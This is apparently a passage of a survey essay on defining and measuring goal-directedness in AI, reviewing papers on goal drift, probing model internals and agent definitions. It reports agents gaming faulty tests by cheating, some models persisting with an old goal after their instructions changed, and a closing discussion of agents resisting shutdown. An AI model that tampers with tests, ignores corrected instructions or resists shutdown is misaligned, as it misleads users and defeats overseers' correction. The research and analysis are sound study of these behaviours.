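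When nobody knows what a system's goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues search through many utility functions and take the highest score. They have to exclude utility functions that refer to the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, they think scoring a language model for the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

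"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on optimal policies for crossing a simulated windy cliff. When the goal was enlarged from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the specified one described it better.

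MEG has two advantages over Kenton and colleagues' test. It measures the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes or no, and it doesn't require researchers to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues point out that researchers can draw the same causal model with or without such variables, and that the earlier test finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

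The disadvantage of MEG is that it covers only situations that actually come up. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's surroundings and scoring it again might distinguish its true goals from outcomes that merely accompany them.

### Can any measure be objective?

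All four definitions leave something for the observer to choose. The italic verdicts in this table are inferences, as in the earlier table:

| Definition | Marble | Thermostat | The observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Yes, weakly | *Yes* | How to describe the system's states |
| Kenton and colleagues | *No* | Only with its creation process | Whether to include the creation process |
| Orseau and colleagues | *Device* | Borderline | Which agents and devices to compare |
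| MacDermott and colleagues | *1 bit per move, or 0* | *1 bit per decision* | The outcomes and the available actions |

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue mainly against maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and against attempts to find goals inside an AI model.

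Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse next to a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so nothing distinguishes seeking the hole from wandering at random. MEG can handle this case, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt it. If every policy has the same average utility, the only model in the set is completely random and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for outcomes that a system can't affect, and the same reasoning covers the black hole. The score could be higher if the utility function rewarded reaching the hole sooner, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on how one describes the outcome.

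The example does reveal a different weakness in MEG, which gives a score of 0 to both a mouse that longs for the black hole and one that dreads it. Hobbes would also score 0 for trying to square the circle, because every policy fails equally. MEG therefore has the same trouble with impossible goals as Nagel's account. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal.

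Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or it may accept any cheese, even cream cheese or cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and no finite number of observations will rule out every possible condition.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a mouse's actions affect the cheese only by way of a lever, its MEG score for pressing the lever is at least as high as its score for getting the cheese. MEG alone therefore can't show that the mouse is trying to get the cheese. But we can disconnect the lever and see whether the mouse keeps pressing it, much as researchers make a rat's food unappealing to find out whether it presses a lever out of habit. We can test between any two descriptions of a goal that predict different behaviour in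 some situation we can arrange. We can't test every pair, so a goal never becomes completely precise, but the result of each test isn't a matter of opinion.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) doesn't allow loops in its causal diagrams, so it can't be applied directly to two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, which creates a loop. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Goal-directedness can therefore be very hard to calculate, but that doesn't make it subjective. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate a score as before, although the score applies only to that rival.

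### Looking for goals inside a model

Filan hoped for a definition that people could check by reading a program's code, without running something potentially dangerous. In a later review of his post, he said he knew of none.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for signs of goal-directedness both in policies and inside language models. One version of their measure is a ratio:

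*G*(*π*) = *P*(*π* | optimised for a random reward) / *P*(*π* | chosen at random)

If half of a collection of policies comes from each source, the ratio equals *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that *π* came from the optimised half. A classifier can learn to estimate *p* from examples. In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed did so less often and could reach more states.

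For language models, Xu and Rivera used a looser substitute. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens per example. They treat this as analogous to the difference between frequent rewards and rare ones, which require more planning. Their classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to tell them apart. It also correctly ranked models trained on a second set of problems by how many tokens per example got feedback.

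The experiment shows that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the trace is goal-directedness, because a model that gets feedback on one random token is still only learning to predict tokens.

Rajcic and Søgaard think such searches are likely to fail because different systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance.

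This doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, who used internal activity rather than raw weights. It also doesn't show that the weights contain no information about the task. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, their weights must differ in some way that simple classifiers couldn't find.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, without anything inside it that stands for cheese. This is a better objection to relying on internal evidence alone, and it resembles the field theorists' claim that a torpedo's circuits don't contain the direction to the ship.

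### Facts that depend on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices an observer must make before judging the system. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency and argue that each one requires such a choice.

We have to draw a boundary to decide what counts as an individual, and the boundary around a person feeling their way with a stick could include the stick or leave it out. Similarly, we have to choose which variables to put in a causal model before we can use it to identify the source of an action. Kenton and colleagues already accepted that their results depend on this choice. If a researcher leaves the cheese out of the model, their method will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

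Whether a thermostat adapts depends on whether switching the heater on counts as a change in behaviour or as part of one fixed rule. A definition also needs to exclude silly goals. Every behaviour is optimal for a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome, and one could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim to later work.

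*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest class.

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be a fact about a system. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Both statements are true, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, the mouse scores 0.53 bits relative to the cheese, with left and right as its options. Anyone who uses that frame and knows the mouse's policy will get the same number.

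The choices are also less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. A utility function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with every behaviour but doesn't help predict any, so its MEG is 0. The rock's supposed goal also scores 0 if the rock can't do anything that would make it look less like a rock. Only some descriptions of the mouse's goal still predict what it does after we move the cheese.

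Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this. They think the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they mainly object to treating a score as the discovery of an underlying property. Okasha could accept it too, because even if a system has a definite score for every goal we can state, the systems with high scores may have nothing else in common and so need not form a natural kind.

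The comparison with speed is inexact because physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, but there is no general formula for converting a mouse's score for finding cheese into its score for finding something yellow. The second score would have to be measured separately, for example by offering the mouse a yellow sponge.

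## Deciding whether a present AI system is goal-directed

Under the accounts of goal-directedness, whether an AI coding assistant has a goal depends on which system is meant. The question could be about the training process, the language model it produced, or the whole assistant. The language model is a network that predicts text. The whole assistant also includes instructions, tools and some way of giving the model the results of its actions.

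### Three candidates

Training adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, to reduce its loss, *L*, a number that is higher the worse the model does on its training examples. In the simplest version, each step is

*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*),

where ∇*L*(*θ*) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and *η* sets the size of the step. Flint's square-root program follows the same rule, with one number in place of billions. The weights move downhill much as a marble does in a bowl. They reach a low loss from many random starting points, and if someone disturbs them slightly halfway through, further training usually brings the loss down again. The weights rarely return to the same values, however, because many different settings have a similarly low loss. Training is persistent and plastic about low loss, not about producing one particular model.

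A model trained to have low loss need not have low loss as its own goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured salmon that left offspring, but the salmon itself swims towards a stream.

Once training stops, the model's weights normally stay fixed. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. A single calculation has no path it could be pushed off, so there is nothing to measure until something feeds the model's outputs back to it. In the assistant, the model reads an instruction and writes a command, a computer runs the command, and the result is added to the text the model reads next.

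All the verdicts in this table are inferences from what defenders of the accounts say about other cases:

| Account | Training process | Model alone | Model with prompt, tools and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | *Yes, the loss acts as an error signal* | *No* | *Yes, if it receives results* |
| Field theory | *Unclear, since a loss surface isn't a physical structure* | *No, only a mechanism* | *Yes, if its surroundings guide it* |
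| Flint | *Yes* | *No* | *Yes, where it recovers from disturbances* |
| Kenton and colleagues | *Yes, together with the model* | *Usually not* | *Yes, if it adapts when its actions have new effects* |
| Self-maintenance | *No* | *No* | *No goal of its own* |

For most practical purposes the last column matters most, because people use whole systems and researchers can disturb them and watch what happens. But a verdict in that column applies only to one combination of model, prompt and tools, so the same model with a different prompt or different tools has to be judged separately.

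### Ability and willingness

A system that fails at a task may have lacked the ability, or it may have had the ability and not used it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

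GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>able</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>).

*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>able</sub> is the best result the model could achieve with its abilities. Lee and McShea's formula for persistence has the same form, but its upper limit is perfection instead of *R*<sub>able</sub>.

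Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and random towers average 15 cm. One model could reach 17.3 cm by measuring carefully but averages 16.6 cm. It gains 1.6 cm over random out of a possible 2.3 cm, so its score is about 0.7. A second model is bad at measuring and could reach only 16.5 cm. It does reach that height, so it scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

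The blocks in the experiments were simulated and between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights.
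- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work out such a division and build it, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights.

To estimate *R*<sub>able</sub>, the researchers tested each model on each part of a task separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task by something that made errors of that size but otherwise chose the best blocks.

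The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but they still seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then started building without doing so.

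A model's score did not always match its success at the task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the two leaders got close to a full score because they built about as well as they had in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect builders in isolation but no better than the others in the full task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter had the opposite effect.

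All eight models are now old, and their scores are no guide to current ones. The method is still useful, but if a model also makes little effort on the separate parts, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A gap between ability and performance also doesn't have to mean that a model lacks goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures only once may be pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

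The measure is meant for systems that can use less than their full capability. A marble always uses all of its capability, so it would presumably get a full score for reaching the bottom of its bowl.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

In a simple test of persistence, Everitt and colleagues also had models build a tower that collapsed partway through, to see whether they would start again. Other researchers have tested whether a model keeps its goal when its surroundings push it towards a different one.

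Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to change. All four drifted from their assigned goal to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 1, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 when a plain instruction set profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it set emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every case. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

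Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, which hardly drifted over 30 rounds of trading. They then let an older model, GPT-4o mini, run the fund until it had drifted, and had a newer model take over its portfolio and the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

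The takeover is a better test of persistence than the emails, because the system starts off course and has to recover. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models only partly recovered. They put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already held, although their instructions required them to sell.

Persistence can also be the problem. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting. An observer who took profit as the goal would have given very high scores to the models that didn't switch.

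### Looking for the goal inside

Okasha thinks a defender of natural kinds should say that a goal-directed system needs an inner state that represents its goal. If that is right, researchers can look for such a state. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as it moved through simple mazes towards a marked square.

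The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well the model did. So the model was following the goal marker rather than a habit such as heading for the lower right corner. But when the researchers put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys help people make progress in games.

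Next they trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and the predicted position of the goal was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. About 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors came from an imprecise internal picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

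A probe can find information that the model never uses. The whole maze was in the prompt, so the model might have carried a copy of the goal's position without using it to choose its moves. To check, the researchers altered the internal activity as if the goal or the model had moved. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once. Altering one layer at the places where the probes had found the map had no effect. So there is fairly good evidence that the model represents the goal, but only weak evidence that it uses this representation to choose its moves.

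*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reports that probes could detect, from the internal activity of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, whether each step of a task was going well. Pushing the activity towards the "success" pattern improved the model's results in preliminary tests. Without that push, the model often kept failing once it had gone wrong. The success signal could be part of a system for correcting errors, although it is not the same as a representation of the goal.

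### When surroundings change what a model pursues

Field theorists would expect much of a system's guidance to come from outside it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that this can be true of AI agents. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

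Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Both the label and the code affected how often agents cheated. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, or that any cheat shows other agents how to do it. Both explanations may be right.

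The shared file resembles a field in that it is physical, it lasts longer than any one agent's work, and an agent can consult it at any point in the task. It is less clear that the file is larger than the agent or contains it. Its effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The result depends on both the surroundings and the mechanism, as it does for the moth and the cockroach under the lamp.

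The guidance could also come from the earlier conversation instead of the file. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. The file no longer contained a cheat, but the model still read the earlier conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

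### One coding agent, four changes

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass. The test checks a function that adds tax to a bill. The agent edits a file, runs the test, edits again, and the test passes. On this evidence its goal could be a function that works, a test that passes, or a programmer who accepts the result, since all three came about together. To find out more, someone has to disturb the agent. Four changes are enough to show what the main ideas mean in practice:

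| Change | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the file that the agent was editing | It repairs the function by another route | Persistence towards a working function |
| | It rewrites the test | Persistence towards a passing test |
| | It repeats the same edit | Little persistence |
| Restart it with a different bug or someone's half-finished repair | It succeeds from most starting points | Plasticity |
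| | It succeeds only from the original one | A fixed routine |
| Change the instruction halfway through | It switches to the new task | The instruction guides it |
| | It carries on as before | The earlier conversation or its training guides it |
| Remove the test results | It fails more often | The results were correcting its errors |
| | It does as well as before | What it already knows is enough for this task |

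An agent that finds the file locked and asks for permission may be just as goal-directed as one that looks for a way around the lock, because it may also have the goal of staying within its authority. The programmer should therefore tell the agent beforehand that other routes are allowed.

Using an incorrect test also helps, as in Vaid's experiments. If the test expects the wrong amount of tax, a working function will fail it, and the agent can't satisfy both candidate goals. To learn whether the agent's goal is to make the test pass or to have the programmer accept the work, the programmer could announce that acceptance now depends on a separate, hidden test. If the agent still tampers with the visible test, its goal is more likely to be making that test pass.

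If the agent ignores a new instruction, two further experiments can help find the cause. The first deletes the earlier conversation and gives the same model the new instruction with the same files. If the model now obeys, the earlier conversation was keeping it on the old task. The second gives the whole conversation to a different model, as Menon and colleagues did. If that model drops the old task, the difference in behavior comes from the models.

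Removing the test results doesn't remove all feedback, because the agent can still read its own code and reason about what it would do. Like a submarine navigating without outside signals, it can accumulate errors, so it may do well for ten steps and badly for a thousand. A fair trial therefore has to include long tasks.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one run of each kind isn't enough. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs before the file is locked and seven of ten afterwards, the difference could easily be luck.

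The programmer would learn from these results which outcome the agent tends towards, how robustly it does so, and what to change to redirect it, but not whether the agent has an end of its own.

### Definitions in use

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. Most of them mention goals, objectives or tasks, but they differ on whose goals these are. Franklin and Graesser (1997) wrote that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) wrote that agents act to "meet their design objectives". A coding agent clearly fits Wooldridge's description. Whether it fits Franklin and Graesser's depends on how the dispute about self-maintenance is resolved. The best-known definition, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, requires only that something senses its environment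 and acts on it, so it includes thermostats.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's. They grade AI systems by their autonomy, their effect on the world, the range of tasks they can do, and the complexity of their goals. The scale for goal complexity runs from 0, for something that pursues no goal and so isn't an agent, to 5, for something that can also generate its own goals without limit. This is a sensible way to sort systems that have goals, but it is less help in deciding which systems have them, because it includes no test for telling a 0 from a 1. A marble fits their description of level 1, pursuing "a single unified goal in a fairly direct manner", unless one already has a reason to deny that it pursues anything.

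They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. This is another reason to judge the deployed system and not the model alone.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects dozens of tests and scales for AI agents under five headings, one of which is goal-directed behaviour. Lassiter and Bent note that even leading AI companies emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which focuses on the result for the user. Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, which is closer to Babcock and McShea's idea of internal control.

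One scale in the collection grades purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for goals that stay robust across different contexts. A system reaches level 3 if it keeps its goal despite distractions, which is roughly what persistence means. Another entry measures recovery as the share of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from an early error or ambiguity. This gives a low score to an agent that rarely goes wrong, because it has little to recover from. An agent that goes wrong in 40 tasks out of 100 and recovers in 20 scores 20%, while one that goes wrong in only 10 and recovers in all of them scores 10%. It would be better to divide by the number of tasks in which something went wrong.

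The EU's AI Act defines AI systems, not agents. Its definition covers machine-based systems that work out "for explicit or implicit objectives" how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and the preamble adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. This wording suits the coding agent well. Its explicit objective is to make the test pass, and training may also have given it an implicit one, such as getting its work accepted. The law can therefore apply to a system before anyone has settled what its real goal is, or whether it has one in any demanding sense. But the definition contains no method for identifying an implicit objective, and without one an observer can attribute such an objective to almost anything. Regulators who need to know a system's objective would therefore still have to run experiments like those above.

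### Do machines have ends of their own?

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that even the term "AI agent" is a mistake. Like Mossio and Bich, Jaeger traces an organism's own goals to the way it maintains itself. Algorithms don't maintain themselves. People supply their objectives, data and computers, so an algorithm always acts on someone else's behalf. Jaeger adds that an organism's physical parts and code are inseparable, whereas engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware. Organisms also face problems that nobody has defined for them, while an algorithm's world consists entirely of well-defined data.

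Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion by applying the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009. They argue that a language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. They also argue that it has no norms or goals it generated itself, and that it is only partly the source of its interaction with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own.

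The first of these points is strongest for the model alone. Using a model doesn't change its weights, but a deployed agent writes notes and files that it reads later, so its activity affects how it behaves afterward. That still falls well short of self-maintenance, because an engineer, rather than the agent, replaces the server if it fails.

Jaeger's point about where goals come from is weaker than it looks, because a goal's outside origin doesn't by itself show that the goal belongs to someone else. A newborn gosling didn't choose to follow its parent either; natural selection built that tendency into it. On the self-maintenance view, the gosling differs from the algorithm because following its parent now helps keep it alive, not because of where the goal came from.

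The philosopher Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the way a system learns can give it goals. Supervised learning trains a system to match examples of correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses rewards. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which the philosopher Fred Dretske considered enough for agency. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the value of an output as a means, and that it produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect what they encounter next. He concludes that these systems are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not.

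Modern language models are a mixed case by this standard, because they first learn to predict text from examples and developers then often train them further with rewards, including rewards for completing long tasks. A coding agent that learned from whether its programs passed their tests would qualify more easily than a model that had only learned to continue text. Butlin's reply fails against anyone who insists on self-maintenance, since a reward during training does nothing to keep the trained system in existence. But Butlin identifies a real difference between machines, which Jaeger's argument leaves out.

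Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning. They accept that people still set most AI goals. But they think even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room has some claim to be an agent, because it uses information and its own resources to accomplish a task. In their view, a grain of dust in a draught has no such claim, even if it moves in the same way. This standard is more useful for engineers than Jaeger's, though it leaves open whether the task matters to the vacuum cleaner.

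### Harm from borrowed ends

A homing torpedo is no less dangerous to a ship for having no goal of its own. How reliably a system causes harm depends on what it steers towards, what it can recover from and what tools it has. Whose goal it is doesn't help predict what the system will do, though it matters for blame and perhaps for whether the system has interests that deserve protection.

The cheating agents are a mild example. Almost all of them broke an explicit rule once they could see an accepted cheat, and they could have done so without caring about passing tests or anything else. If code that fakes its results is used to calculate real tax bills, customers will pay the wrong amounts.

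An AI system may resist being switched off even if it doesn't value its own existence in the way that Mossio and Bich attribute to organisms. Staying on can be useful for almost any task, and an agent that reliably removes obstacles to finishing its work may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems that use unethical or unsafe means in pursuit of a longer-term goal. They point out that many ethical rules, such as the rule that one may make money but not by fraud, work by making people less than fully goal-directed. Menon and colleagues make a related point about drift, that an agent that nothing can distract from its goal may also be one that its operators can't correct.

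How easily people can correct a system depends partly on what is guiding it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade working around it. After reading the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the shared file showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the file labelled the same cheat "accepted".
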